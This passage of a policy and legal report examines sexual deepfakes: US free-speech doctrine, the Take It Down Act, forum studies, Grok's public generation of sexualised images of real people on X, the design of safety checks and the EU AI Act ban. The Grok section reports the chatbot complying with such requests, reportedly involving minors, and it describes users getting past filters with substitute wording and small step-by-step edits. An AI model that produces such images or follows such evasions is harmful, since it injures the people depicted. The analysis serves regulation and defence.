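That matters in the United States because the First Amendment makes it hard for governments to ban expression for what it depicts. Courts normally uphold such a ban only if it serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary, and they have rarely accepted offensiveness as a compelling interest. In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), a parody advertisement with a small-print disclaimer showed the preacher Jerry Falwell appearing to describe a drunken sexual encounter with his mother. The Supreme Court ruled that Falwell could not recover damages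 just because the parody was outrageous. Courts have also generally refused to let states criminalise written sexual fantasies about real people. Noti-Victor highlighted Sobel's question of how such a story differs from a realistic image that misleads nobody.

If a state defends its law as a ban on deception, that defence covers only images that deceive, so an image stamped as fake should fall outside the law. To punish people for stamped images too, the state must defend a ban on certain depictions as such. Sobel thinks these bans are right, because pornographic deepfakes do harm whether or not anyone believes them, but expects courts to have trouble with them. In cases about other outrageous images, such as doctored sexual pictures of children, judges have avoided the problem by treating fictional depictions as if they were factual records. That is difficult when the image is stamped as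 fictional.

A state's best answer to the comparison with written fantasies is probably that deepfakes look real. A photorealistic picture may humiliate the person in it, and stay in a viewer's mind, in a way that a written description does not. But a court could reasonably demand evidence that pictures have these effects.

### Privacy, sexual autonomy and defamation

Keren-Paz (2025), in *Pornographic Deep Fakes*, treated the wrong as an invasion of privacy, writing mainly about English civil law. That law can protect private information whether or not it is true. Keren-Paz compared a private subject to a gene, and the possible facts about it to the gene's variants. If the look of a woman's naked body is private, then every depiction of it without her consent intrudes on that subject, accurate or not. A rule that covered only accurate images would also force a woman to discuss in court how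 closely the fake resembled her body, which is what she wants to keep private.

The comparison works best when viewers take the fake for real, because they then think they have learned something private. Keren-Paz also defended liability for "known fakes", which are labeled as fake, but more tentatively, arguing among other things that they humiliate women and drive them out of public life. Those are strong reasons for liability, though they concern harassment and discrimination more than secrecy.

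A principle of sexual autonomy explains the stamped image more easily. If a woman is entitled to decide who may use a realistic likeness of her body for sexual purposes, what viewers believe makes no difference. The principle also best explains why English law makes it an offence to create such an image, since she may never learn that it exists. But the principle is hard to limit, because a private sketch also uses her likeness without permission. Keren-Paz would impose no civil liability on a man who makes a fake only for himself, except perhaps if she finds out. English criminal law covers only realistic images, so it applies to his private fake but not to a private sketch.

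In the United States, Kugler and Pace argued that courts should treat bans on pornographic deepfakes like bans on sharing real intimate images. The supreme courts of Vermont and Illinois have upheld bans on sharing real images, largely to protect privacy. Those rulings are hard to extend to deepfakes because, as Sobel points out, a deepfake doesn't record a private moment. Congress's new offences also treat the two kinds of image differently. For a real image, prosecutors must show that the publisher knew or should have known that the person had a reasonable expectation of privacy when somebody took or obtained it. For a forgery, they must show lack of consent instead, presumably because a forgery doesn't record a private moment.

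Other scholars would rely on defamation, which protects reputation against false statements and has a long-settled relationship with free speech. A defamation claim suits a case where an employer mistakes an unstamped fake for a real photograph, but it is much weaker if a stamp identifies the image as fake. In *Charleston v. News Group Newspapers* (1995), two soap-opera actors sued over published pictures that showed their faces on pornographic bodies. They lost because the accompanying article made clear that the pictures were fake, and the House of Lords refused to consider separately the readers who had looked only at the pictures.

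Keren-Paz cites Abigail George, who argues instead that a realistic fake can be defamatory even when viewers know it is synthetic. George relied on *Burton v. Crowell* (1936), in which an American court let a man sue over a cigarette advertisement. A trick of perspective in the photograph made him look obscene, although no sensible reader would have believed what it seemed to show. One unusual case is weak support for a general rule. A woman who sues for defamation must also argue that a sexual image lowers her in the eyes of right-thinking people, and Keren-Paz would rather courts did not endorse that idea. Defamation law is therefore most useful against the part of the harm that labeling the image as fake could have prevented.

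### Surveys and victims' accounts

Research can partly answer how much harm a deepfake still does once it is labelled. In Kugler and Pace's main survey, labels made no difference to how wrong people found pornographic deepfakes. Respondents were more lenient towards non-pornographic videos that didn't show inherently damaging conduct such as illegal drug use. In one of two follow-ups, respondents wanted both civil and criminal liability for creating deepfakes. In the other, they judged making and spreading a pornographic deepfake to be as harmful as spreading a real intimate image, and slightly more blameworthy. These judgements can help a legislature set penalties, but they are not evidence of injury.

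In *Violation of my body*, Brigham, Wei and colleagues (2024) asked 315 people in the US to imagine that somebody had used AI to make a video of them without their knowledge. The 18 scenarios varied what the video showed (a sexual act, a sport or the person talking), whether a partner or a stranger made it, and whether the motive was harm, entertainment or sexual pleasure. Each respondent read three scenarios and rated how acceptable it would be to create, share or look for the video. Respondents strongly opposed creating the videos and opposed sharing them even more, especially if they were sexual. Some were more tolerant of looking for them. No scenario mentioned a label saying the video was AI-made, so respondents may have imagined viewers who took it for real. However, they objected to creating the video even when nobody had yet shared it.

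Victims describe injuries that a label saying the material was fake would have done little to prevent. Rana Ayyub, an Indian investigative journalist whose account Keren-Paz cites, could tell that the body in a viral sexual video with her face was not hers. She still ended up in hospital with heart palpitations and anxiety, and afterwards censored what she posted online. Some of the people who harassed her, though, may have believed the video was real. Breeze Liu, whom Shannon Stall quotes in a law-review article, learned from a friend that pornographic images carried her face. She felt violated by people looking at the images, and described seeing the number of views and thinking of "how many people have violated you".

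A labeled fake could also lower viewers' opinion of a woman for something they know she never did. In psychological research by Daniel Wegner that Keren-Paz cites, people who read that "Jeanie did not slap her little brother" thought less of Jeanie, by about as much as people who read that she did. Some of the harm that remains after a fake is labeled may therefore come from false suggestion, as with the viewers who still held a fictional official's deepfaked confession against him. That harm could exist alongside the humiliation, and none of these studies separates the two.

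### Visible fakes and the remaining uses of marks

*The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (Ding and Suresh, 2025) describes freely available face-swapping models and nearly 200 "nudifying" programs that turn an ordinary photograph into a sexual image within minutes. The results often look fake, and many of the programs label their output "AI-generated" or "FAKE". The paper quotes one deepfake maker who thought a woman could avoid any damage by saying that the picture wasn't her.

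Ding and Suresh argued that policies that stop at transparency are based on the same mistaken assumption, that a noticeably fake image is not harmful enough to regulate. Their example was NIST's 2024 survey, but the objection applies mainly to the survey's labelling methods, since it also covers filtering and hash matching. They objected to filtering because keyword filters suit generators that take written prompts, whereas a nudifying program needs only a photograph. They objected to matching because a database of illegal images is harder to compile for adults than for children, since an image of an adult doesn't show whether the person consented.

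They did accept that transparency measures might help with accountability and moderation. Watermarks and signed records have a further use in American law, because Congress made publishing a real intimate image and publishing a forgery separate crimes. These marks could help a prosecutor decide which crime to charge, and therefore whether to prove an expectation of privacy, for a real image, or a lack of consent, for a forgery. Threatening to publish an intimate image of an adult to extort money also carries a different maximum sentence depending on the image's origin, with two years in prison for a real image and 18 months for a forgery.

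Whether the woman can sue in federal court may also depend on how the picture was made. A 2022 law lets people sue over the disclosure of real intimate images, but the National Association of Attorneys General's *Congress's Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery* describes its application to digital forgeries as unsettled. Proof that an AI system made the picture could therefore clear her name with an employer but weaken her lawsuit.

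Marks help less with tracing and moderation, because a free face-swapping program on someone's own computer doesn't have to mark its images or keep a log. Moderators who use marks to decide what to review first still need to find out whether the person in the image consented.

### The 48-hour takedown duty

Since 19 May 2026, the Take It Down Act has required covered platforms, which include most sites built around users' posts, to accept requests to remove intimate images published without the subject's consent. The subject must sign the request, provide contact details, identify the image well enough for the platform to find it, and briefly state a good-faith belief that the image is not consensual. The platform then has 48 hours to remove it and must make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies.

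A platform can comply without a detector because it has to remove both recorded and generated images. A stamp should also make little difference. The definition of a digital forgery requires that an image be indistinguishable from an authentic one, but the removal duty covers the broader category of intimate visual depictions. A woman can therefore plausibly demand the removal of a stamped or clumsy fake even if publishing it was not a federal crime. Hash matching can find exact copies, but a cropped repost is arguably not identical, so she may have to send another request.

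This simplicity also makes the duty easy to misuse. A platform that removes an image in good faith is immune from claims over the removal, even if the image turns out to be lawful. If it breaks the rules, it risks a civil penalty of up to $53,088 per violation, according to the FTC's *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026). Suppose a moderator is 95 percent sure a request is baseless. If every wrong refusal brought the full penalty, refusing would cost the platform an average of 0.05 × $53,088, or about $2,650. Few posts are worth that much to a platform. Real penalties will be much less certain, but removal is still safer.

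*A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025), an essay on a technology law blog, warned that the removal system could affect a broader range of content than the criminal offence. For example, the offence excludes matters of public concern, but the removal duty has no such exception. The Act also gives the person who posted an image no procedure for contesting its removal.

The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, enforces the duty. The FTC (2026) opened a website for complaints about platforms that ignore removal requests or have no way to make them. Shortly before the deadline, it sent reminders to large companies including Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and X, according to ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act*. A day after the deadline, it warned 12 "nudify" websites, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12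 ‘nudify’ websites* (2026). It told the sites to comply immediately, citing failures such as having no removal process, but added that the letters were not a formal determination that the sites had broken the law.

A removal process may achieve little on such a site. If the site delivers a fake privately to the customer who ordered it, the woman shown has no published image to report and may not know the fake exists. The Act also does not expressly allow her to sue a platform that ignores her removal request. In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) advised people whose requests are ignored to report the platform to the agency.

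### Activity on deepfake forums

Criminal penalties might still deter people from making and sharing the images. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, looked for this effect around two events. The House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act on 28 April 2025, and MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for sexual deepfakes, closed on 5 May after a service provider dropped it. They counted weekly activity from November 2024 to September 2025 on 4chan and on two large pornography sites that they left unnamed.

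They needed an estimate of what would have happened without the two events, and built one with a method called synthetic control. For each deepfake forum, they found a weighted average of other sexual forums on the same site that closely followed its activity before the events. The gap between the deepfake forum and that average after the events is the estimated effect. To judge whether it could be chance, they calculated

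R = (mean squared gap after the events) / (mean squared gap before them)

They then repeated the calculation for each comparison forum, as if the events had targeted that forum. If a deepfake forum has the largest R of *N* forums, the p-value is 1/*N*.

| Forum | Average change in weekly posts | Rank of R | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, fakes and deepfakes | +737 | 1st of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | +103 | 1st of 51 | 0.020 |
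| Website B, "Fakes" | +17 | 23rd of 43 | 0.535 |
| Website B, "Celebrities" | −65 | 8th of 48 | 0.167 |
| 4chan, adult requests | +3,294 | 1st of 10 | 0.100 |

Because there were only ten forums to rank, the lowest possible p-value for 4chan was 0.1. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro read the text of 1,000 opening posts on 4chan's request board and classed 86.1 percent as requests for fake sexual images. The board matters because posters often described the targets as girlfriends, wives, coworkers or classmates.

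The study found no sustained fall in sexual deepfake activity on any of the three sites, and the one decline in the table could easily be chance. The evidence that the law and the shutdown caused the increases is much weaker. On Website A, activity began to diverge from the estimate in mid-March, before either event and around the time of a compliance deadline under the UK's Online Safety Act. The comparison forums also can't control for anything that favoured AI images in particular. If generators became better or easier to use during those months, AI forums could have grown faster than other pornography forums without any change in the law.

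Some of the growth probably came from former MrDeepfakes users, but they are unlikely to explain all of it. That site had received 48,734 posts over about seven years, or roughly 130 a week. Even if its weekly rate was several times higher near the end, the increase on Website A alone would have been at least as large.

The data end more than seven months before platforms had to honour removal requests, and Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro saw no evidence that the three sites were taking images down. Their results therefore concern the threat of prosecution and the loss of one large site. They do not show whether the 48-hour removal requirement will reduce the circulation of these images.

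## Sexual images made by Grok on X

On the request boards described above, someone who wanted a fake sexual image of a coworker had to wait for another user to make one. From December 2025, they could ask Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, and Grok would post the image as a public reply in the same thread. The image harmed the woman in it even though anyone who saw the reply could see that Grok had made it. A label or watermark would have given those viewers no new information.

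### From release to investigation

*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) describes the four steps people used to take to make and share a sexual deepfake: finding a tool, obtaining a photograph of the target, generating the image in private and publishing it somewhere else. On X, the photograph was often already in the thread, and Grok generated and published the image in a single step.

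According to Privacy International's *Collateral Damage*, users had Grok sexualise ordinary photographs of women, celebrities, politicians and reportedly minors. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that studies online abuse, estimated that Grok made millions of sexualised images of real people in the weeks after the release. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites the Center's figure of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse.

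*Musks Chatbot Grok verbreitet weiter sexualisierte Deepfakes* (Jaruszewski, 2026) reported that Grok was still producing such pictures on 7 January. Two days later, X limited image generation and editing through the Grok account to paying subscribers. The paywall reduces the number of people who can request such pictures and leaves a payment record, but a subscriber's request does the same harm as anyone else's. On 14 January, X announced technical restrictions meant to stop Grok from editing real people into revealing clothing.

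Despite the restrictions, *Wired* found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes of celebrities and of an American elected official on Grok's own website in June, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). Guides to getting round the restrictions were circulating openly. In its stock-market filing, SpaceX, which by then owned Grok's developer, xAI, estimated the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million.

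The European Commission opened a formal investigation of X in early 2026 under the Digital Services Act. The case still appeared to be open on 3 December, when Vergnolle called it a critical stress test for the Act. Vergnolle asked whether Europe needed more AI rules or needed to enforce the ones it had. By 15 January, 57 members of the European Parliament had already called for a ban on AI nudity apps, as MLex's *EU lawmakers call for banning AI-generated nudity apps under AI Act* (2026) recorded, and they got one within the year.

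### A sample of public requests

Fontana and colleagues studied how often Grok still made such images after the January restrictions. X had refused their request for research data, so they set up ten accounts to view Grok's public replies at random times between 19 February and 27 March 2026. They collected 2,039,067 conversations. Grok had generated an image in 51,477 of them, and the researchers could still retrieve pictures from 50,041 of those.

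In 1,526 of these conversations (3.05 percent), a user explicitly asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok complied. In 57 of the 1,526, the user wrote as if they were the person in the picture. Excluding those 57 lowers the share to 2.94 percent.

The rate describes only the period after the restrictions. The researchers had no comparable sample from before January, so they could not say whether the restrictions had helped. The rate also does not show how often Grok refused, because they analysed only conversations in which it had produced an image. They could not retrieve the images from 1,436 conversations. X may have taken some of these images down, and those could have included some of the worst.

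A second language model sorted the 1,526 requests into types. Most conversations fell under two or more, so the shares add up to well over 100 percent.

| Type of edit | Share of conversations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| More revealing clothes | 60.4% | Opening the top two buttons of a shirt |
| A sexualised outfit | 54.1% | A black bunny suit |
| Removing clothing or increasing nudity | 42.2% | Opening a denim shirt |
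| A particular costume | 28.4% | Moving an outfit from one picture to another |
| Effects, props or extra people | 25.5% | Adding a partner who embraces the subject |
| Pose or camera angle | 20.2% | A sexual position |
| Material or transparency | 14.7% | Turning a dress transparent red |
| A larger body part | 10.3% | Bigger buttocks |
| The cut of a garment | 9.9% | A shorter skirt |
| Swimwear | 5.2% | A black micro bikini |
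| The face | 5.1% | A tongue sticking out |

Revealing clothes and sexualised outfits head the table, although those were the edits that X had said in January it would stop.

In 85.9 percent of the conversations the user targeted a single person, and 80.9 percent of all targets looked feminine. The software that classified the targets was nearly always right about gender presentation, but it matched the human answer on whether a target was a public figure only 52 percent of the time. The human annotators often disagreed with one another on this too. The software's estimate that private individuals made up 22.7 percent of targets is therefore rough, but targets evidently did not have to be famous. Even the most frequent named targets appeared in only 28 conversations each.

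The 1,526 cases came from 839 users, about 4 percent of everyone in the sample who had asked for an image. Nine of them accounted for a fifth of the cases. Even with cases this concentrated, suspending accounts could have prevented at most 45 percent of them, because the rest were users' first cases. The 170 users with more than one case had 857 between them. Subtracting each user's first leaves 687 cases that X would have prevented if it had banned every user after one case and nobody had opened a new account.

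### How 2,643 flags became 1,526 cases

The 50,000 conversations were too many to review by hand, so Fontana and colleagues first screened them with Qwen3.5, a vision-language model. They gave the model the earlier post, the user's request and Grok's reply, with the pictures. They used it to classify whether the user had asked for a sexualised image of a real person and whether Grok had supplied it. The model flagged 2,643 conversations as meeting both criteria. One researcher reviewed all of these and confirmed 1,526.

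So 1,117 of the flags, or 42 percent, were false alarms by the reviewer's standard. This sounds like a poor classifier, but it raised a false alarm in only 1,117 of the roughly 48,500 conversations that were not confirmed cases, which is 2.3 percent. The trouble is that confirmed cases were rare. Let *b* be the share of abusive conversations and *f* the false-alarm rate, and suppose that the classifier misses nothing. The share of its flags that are right is then

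*b* / (*b* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

With *b* at 3.05 percent and *f* at 2.3 percent, about 58 percent of the classifier's flags would be correct. The same classifier would be correct in about 95 percent of its flags on a site where 30 percent of requests were abusive, but in only about 12 percent where 0.3 percent were. A provider therefore can't assume that an accuracy figure from someone else's test will hold for its own users.

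Missed cases are harder to count. Three of the researchers labelled a test sample of 100 flagged and 100 unflagged conversations. The model had found 98.5 percent of the sexual requests in the sample, which is what a single miss would produce. If it missed the same share of all 47,398 unflagged conversations, one in a hundred, there were about 470 further cases, and the true rate was nearer 4 percent than 3. An estimate based on a single miss is very uncertain, and sampling error would allow anything from a dozen to about 2,500 further cases. The range from 2.94 to 3.05 percent reflects only whether the 57 first-person requests are counted, so it is not a margin of error.

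The three researchers also disagreed about the answers. Their agreement was about 0.73, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They differed over whether a picture showed a real person, whether the edited picture showed the same person as the original, and whether the result was intimate. A classifier trained on such judgements will have the same uncertainty. Some of the 1,117 rejected flags were presumably for borderline pictures whose subjects would have objected to them.

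The two-stage method worked well for research because it spared a person from reading 95 percent of the conversations. A provider that must decide before a picture appears has no time for the second stage, so it has to act on the flag alone or on the flag's underlying score.

### Four places for a check

The check that takes the least computation is to screen the text of a request before the system generates anything. This catches users who ask Grok to undress someone. It works poorly when a user attaches photographs of a woman and a costume and asks Grok to swap the clothes, because the words are harmless and the meaning depends on the pictures. Users also learn substitute words. In an audit of 43 incidents on X, cited by Fontana and colleagues, the researcher D. Lefkowitz collected terms that people had used to get past Grok's safeguards.

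A check on the source image tests whether it shows a real, identifiable person, and perhaps whether that person looks like a child. Whether the person is real matters because putting an invented character in a bunny suit wrongs nobody. The check can mistake an invented person for a real one if the picture is photorealistic, or a real person for a drawing if a selfie is heavily filtered.

An output classifier checks the finished picture, so users can't get around it by substituting words in the request. But most such classifiers check for nudity, and a woman in a bunny suit isn't nude. The same picture could be an ordinary party photograph. The edited picture is abusive because she was wearing a coat in the original, which the classifier can detect only by comparing the two.

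That comparison becomes difficult when the user proceeds in small steps. Suppose that software scores how sexualised a picture is, from 0 to 100, and blocks any edit that raises the score by more than 15. A woman's photograph starts at 5. The user asks for an open collar, then a shorter skirt, then wet fabric, then a different pose, and each edit adds 12. No single edit breaks the rule, but the last picture scores 53. If *s*₀ is the score of the original and *sₙ* the score after *n* edits, the total change is the sum of the steps:

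*sₙ* − *s*₀ = (*s*₁ − *s*₀) + (*s*₂ − *s*₁) + … + (*sₙ* − *sₙ*₋₁)

Limiting the increase from each edit does not limit the total increase over several edits. The remedy is to consider the whole conversation and compare every result with the original photograph. The second edit, at 24 points above the original, would then already exceed the limit. Fontana and colleagues recommend checking the context, source picture and result together in this way before Grok posts anything. They call the abuse incremental, though they do not report how many conversations involved several rounds of editing.

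The user can still get around the comparison by saving the first result and uploading it in a new conversation, where it counts as the original. A provider that watermarks its output and checks uploads for the mark can recognise the picture as an earlier edit. With an identifier in the watermark, it could also retrieve the photograph the user started from, but only if it keeps copies of people's photographs. A fixed limit on the final score would avoid the need to store them, but it would also block someone who only wanted a different sky behind an existing beach picture.

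### What can stand in for consent

None of these checks can establish whether the woman agreed, and the researchers could not establish it either. They used grammar as a clue, separating the 57 users who wrote about themselves from the 1,469 who wrote about somebody else, but warned that neither wording proves whether the person agreed. A live system could not rely on this distinction, because a user who wanted a picture of his neighbour could write "me".

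The usual substitute is to refuse every sexualising edit of a real person, whoever asks. This prevents a performer from making such edits to pictures of herself, and a shop from putting a swimsuit on a model who has signed a contract for that. It also blocks some political mockery. One of the confirmed cases in the study was a request to put Donald Trump in a gothic bunny costume, which many people would call satire and would be lawful in many countries.

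How much those losses should count depends on how bad each mistake is. Let *H* be the harm of publishing an abusive image and *L* the loss from refusing a legitimate edit. If the probability that a request is abusive is *p*, refusing is better when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*, which is the same as

*p* > *L* / (*L* + *H*)

If publishing an abusive image is 50 times as bad as refusing a legitimate edit, the system should refuse whenever the probability of abuse is above about 2 percent. The flags in the study were right 58 percent of the time, so they would justify refusal despite their many false alarms. Refusal seems clearly correct for a nude image of a private person, because she can't undo the publication and the disappointed user can go elsewhere. But publishing an image of a head of government in a silly costume is much less harmful, and refusing political satire does more harm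 than wasting a minute of the user's time.

Among the confirmed cases, requests about other people outnumbered first-person requests by 26 to 1, which is another reason to refuse. However, the ratio leaves out much of the downside of refusing, because it does not count requests that only resemble abusive ones, such as those from a swimwear shop or a medical illustrator.

The alternative to blanket refusal is to ask for consent. In *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026), AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns on automated decision-making, proposed a mandatory consent request for depictions of real people. A tick-box would be no better proof of consent than the word "me" in a prompt. A reliable check would have to contact the person shown and confirm her identity, perhaps by matching a live picture of her face. Most casual users would not bother, and the company would hold biometric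 data about people who make sexual images of themselves. That may be acceptable for a specialised adult service, but for a chatbot that posts its results in public, blanket refusal is simpler and probably better.

### Providers' written rules

Grok made the images even though xAI's acceptable use policy, as it stood when the scandal began, prohibited depicting the likenesses of real people in a pornographic manner. The clause addressed only content, not consent or deception. As worded, it barred a performer from using her own likeness but let a stranger argue that a bikini is not pornography. X's restriction of 14 January covered revealing clothing, so the written rules no longer left room for that argument.

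OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 addressed the two kinds of harm in separate clauses. One prohibited non-consensual intimate content, which depends on what the image shows and whether the person shown consented. Another prohibited using a person's likeness without consent in ways that could confuse people about authenticity, which depends on deception as well as consent. Google's policy of December 2024 similarly separated them. It banned facilitating non-consensual intimate imagery, and it banned sexually explicit content made for gratification, whoever it shows. Separately, it banned impersonating someone without disclosure to deceive, and passing off generated content as solely human work.

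An "AI-generated" label therefore matters under some clauses of Google's policy but not others. A labelled imitation of a politician giving a speech may comply with the rule on impersonation, because the label discloses that AI made it, but a label does not make a sexual image of that politician acceptable.

A provider also needs a system that enforces its written rules. *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Köver, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Google block prompts that ask for a person to appear naked or in a sexual act, but that researchers have found ways around the blocks. Providers differ less in what they prohibit than in how hard their systems make it to get a prohibited picture.

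### The EU ban on systems that make such images

EU law stopped leaving that to the providers on 2 December 2026. Earlier EU rules had dealt with deepfakes indirectly, as matters of privacy and transparency, and Michael McNamara, one of the Parliament's negotiators, told Euronews (2026) that lawmakers saw a gap. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, filled it by adding a prohibition to Article 5 of the AI Act. A parallel clause covers child sexual abuse material.

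Point (ba) prohibits selling, supplying or using an AI system that generates or manipulates realistic material of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without consent. The ban covers sound as well as images and video. Consent must be freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit, and must apply to that particular generation or manipulation. Yokota (2026) points out in *What does the EU ban on nonconsensual sexual AI content cover?* that a woman who posts a holiday photograph has not agreed to anything that software later makes from it. Labelling the output doesn't amount to consent either.

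According to the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that open the regulation, "realistic" refers to a credible depiction of the person's face, voice or body, even if the scene is absurd or the body doesn't match the person's real one. The ban would therefore cover a lifelike nude of a minister floating over the Eiffel Tower, although nobody would think it had happened and Article 50 might not require a label. Cartoons and physically impossible bodies are not covered. That exclusion makes sense for caricature, but a user who exaggerates a woman's body far enough could argue that the ban no longer applies.

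The prohibition's list of intimate parts includes genitals, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts. According to the recitals, the prohibition does not cover realistic, partly nude pictures that reveal none of these. A picture of someone in an ordinary bikini or bunny suit is therefore generally outside it, unless the picture also shows sexually explicit activity. Many of the images that Fontana and colleagues counted as abuse would probably not have breached the ban if it had applied in March. X's January restriction is broader than the law on this point.

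Under paragraph 1a, a provider is responsible, among other cases, when its system is intended to make such material, such as a nudifying app. Providers of these systems can comply only by securing consent, and under the recitals they are expected to distribute the systems in a way that allows consent to be reliably collected and proved.

The other case covers general-purpose systems such as Grok. It applies when the forbidden output is both reasonably foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. A prompt that produces such an image on most attempts would meet the reproducibility requirement, while a single image that nobody can obtain again would not. After January 2026, providers of image editors would find it hard to claim that they had not foreseen such requests.

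Lawyers will argue about which safeguards are adequate. The Act refers to safeguards that "reliably prevent" the output and correct reported misuse. The recitals are more lenient. Under them, measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. They list measures at every stage, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, detecting abuse and acting on reports. Suppose a chatbot produced a prohibited image in 1 percent of its image conversations. That could be a sufficient reduction if the rate had been 20 percent a month earlier, but a million conversations would still produce 10,000 prohibited images. A regulator would probably have to compare the system with its competitors, whose filters also let some prohibited images through.

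The rule for users is simpler. They breach it only if they use a system for the purpose of making such material, so accidentally generating a nude does not breach it, and neither does lawful work with a badly protected system. Paragraph 1b also excludes edits that neither increase the exposure of intimate parts nor change the nature of a sexual act. Adjusting the contrast of an existing intimate picture or adding a heading to it does not count as manipulation under the ban. Adding an "AI-generated" stamp would also be excluded, though other laws may still forbid sharing the picture.

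The recitals protect several lawful uses that a crude filter would block. These include virtual try-on and medical simulations, where the software exposes nothing intimate or the person has explicitly consented. The recitals also allow doctors to use such systems on patients who are unable to consent. The ban does not require providers to block these uses, although a provider that blocks them all still complies.

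Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*. Jarovsky notes that, as under Article 50, the limit is the higher figure for large companies and the lower one for small and medium-sized ones. A company with a turnover of €10 billion therefore risks up to €700 million, while a nudifying site with a turnover of €2 million risks at most €140,000.

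National authorities and the Commission's AI Office share enforcement, and people can complain to them or go to court. In Germany, the Federal Network Agency enforces the ban and, according to Köver, has received more than 40 new posts for its AI work. The Commission published draft guidelines on the day the ban took effect and is accepting comments until 8 January 2027, so providers are working from the recitals for now. It also used the Digital Services Act to ask Apple's and Google's app stores, Google Search and Meta what they were doing about nudifying apps. Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen said when announcing the ban that removing such content afterwards, "or being transparent about it", was not nearly enough.

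### Offences on tools, and the tools that remain

Britain has added new offences to the Sexual Offences Act 2003, in sections 66I to 66L, that cover purported intimate image generators. *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), non-statutory guidance that the Home Office issued to police on 15 October, describes these as tools that create or share fake intimate images. A separate offence of creating an image applies to the individual user. The new offences give the police a reason to pursue one supplier of a tool instead of each of its customers.

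Both approaches work best against a company that can be found and has something to lose. A provider that runs its model on its own servers can read requests, filter outputs, close accounts and fix weaknesses quickly. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download gives up all these controls, because users run the model on their own computers and can remove any filter that comes with it.

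Making the original developer liable would not bring the copies back. Köver reports a warning from AlgorithmWatch that liability for every conceivable misuse would stifle open research and leave the market to the few large companies that already dominate it. EU law takes a middle course. A person who deliberately modifies an open model, for instance by removing its safeguards, becomes responsible for the result as a new system. The recitals also make open release a factor in deciding which corrections are reasonable. Holding the person who modified the model responsible is right, but it helps only if somebody can find them. If they use the modified model only privately, the Act's exemption for personal use seems to apply too, which leaves only the criminal laws on creating and sharing images.

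The ban clearly covers a site that sells nudified pictures to Europeans, but it may be hard to enforce. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and concluded that most of the harm occurs on small sites, often offshore. They linked 50 members, 46 of them women, to sexual deepfakes in some way. Only eight, all women, appeared in manipulated images that were still online. "Gateway" pages, which put a link to a nudifying app beside a politician's portrait or biography, were more common and were found for 22 members. These pages don't generate images themselves, so a ban on AI systems does not obviously apply to them, and Shultz and colleagues want the rules to cover them. They also want to impose duties on the businesses that these sites depend on, including payment providers, hosts and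 domain registrars, and to make search engines remove domains that authorities have seized. Searches for 26 of the members still returned results from seized or removed domains.

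## Real and generated child sexual abuse material

A filter on an image generator will always block some sexual pictures that wrong nobody, because adults can consent to sexual images of themselves. Children cannot consent, so the remaining questions about a sexual image of a child are what it shows and whether somebody abused a real child to make it. British and EU law cover realistic images whether or not somebody abused a real child to make them. In the United States, that difference can determine whether a person who keeps such an image at home has committed a crime.

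### The child in front of the camera

American governments can ban obscenity, a narrow category that the Supreme Court defined in *Miller v. California* (1973). A work is obscene if the average person, applying community standards, would find that it appeals to prurient interest, if it shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and if it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the Court let states also ban sexual images of children that are not obscene.

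The Court's main reasons concerned the children in the images. The images are a permanent record of their abuse, circulation makes the injury worse, and sales give people a motive to produce more. The Court also thought any value the images had was slight.

The harm in *Ferber* depends on the film's true origin, meaning what somebody did to a child to produce it, so it fits neither of the two kinds neatly. It doesn't lie only in what the film shows, because a replica made without any child could look identical and nobody would have suffered in the making. It also doesn't depend on a false belief about origin, because the film injures the child even when everyone knows it is authentic.

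The Court applied the same reasoning to possession at home. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), it had ruled that a state cannot punish someone merely for possessing obscene material in his own house. *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) refused to extend that protection to sexual images of real children. Unlike Georgia, which had been trying to protect the owner's mind, Ohio was trying to protect victims by destroying the market for these images.

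### Ashcroft and the PROTECT Act

In 1996, Congress extended the federal ban to any image that "appears to be" of a minor engaged in sexually explicit conduct, including computer-generated images. The Supreme Court struck down that extension in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). The Court held that it had allowed a ban in *Ferber* because of how people produce such material, and that an image made without a child "records no crime and creates no victims by its production." Congress also had not limited the ban to obscenity, so it could have covered serious films about teenagers.

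The Court did not rule on a separate provision, which nobody had challenged, covering morphed images, meaning innocent pictures of real children altered to make them sexual. It did remark that such images affect the interests of real children. Federal appeals courts have since upheld convictions for morphed images, although Sobel objects that judges did so by treating fictional depictions as factual records. The provision covers images "created, adapted, or modified" to show an identifiable minor, so it should also apply when software trained on a real child's ordinary photographs generates an entirely new image of this kind.

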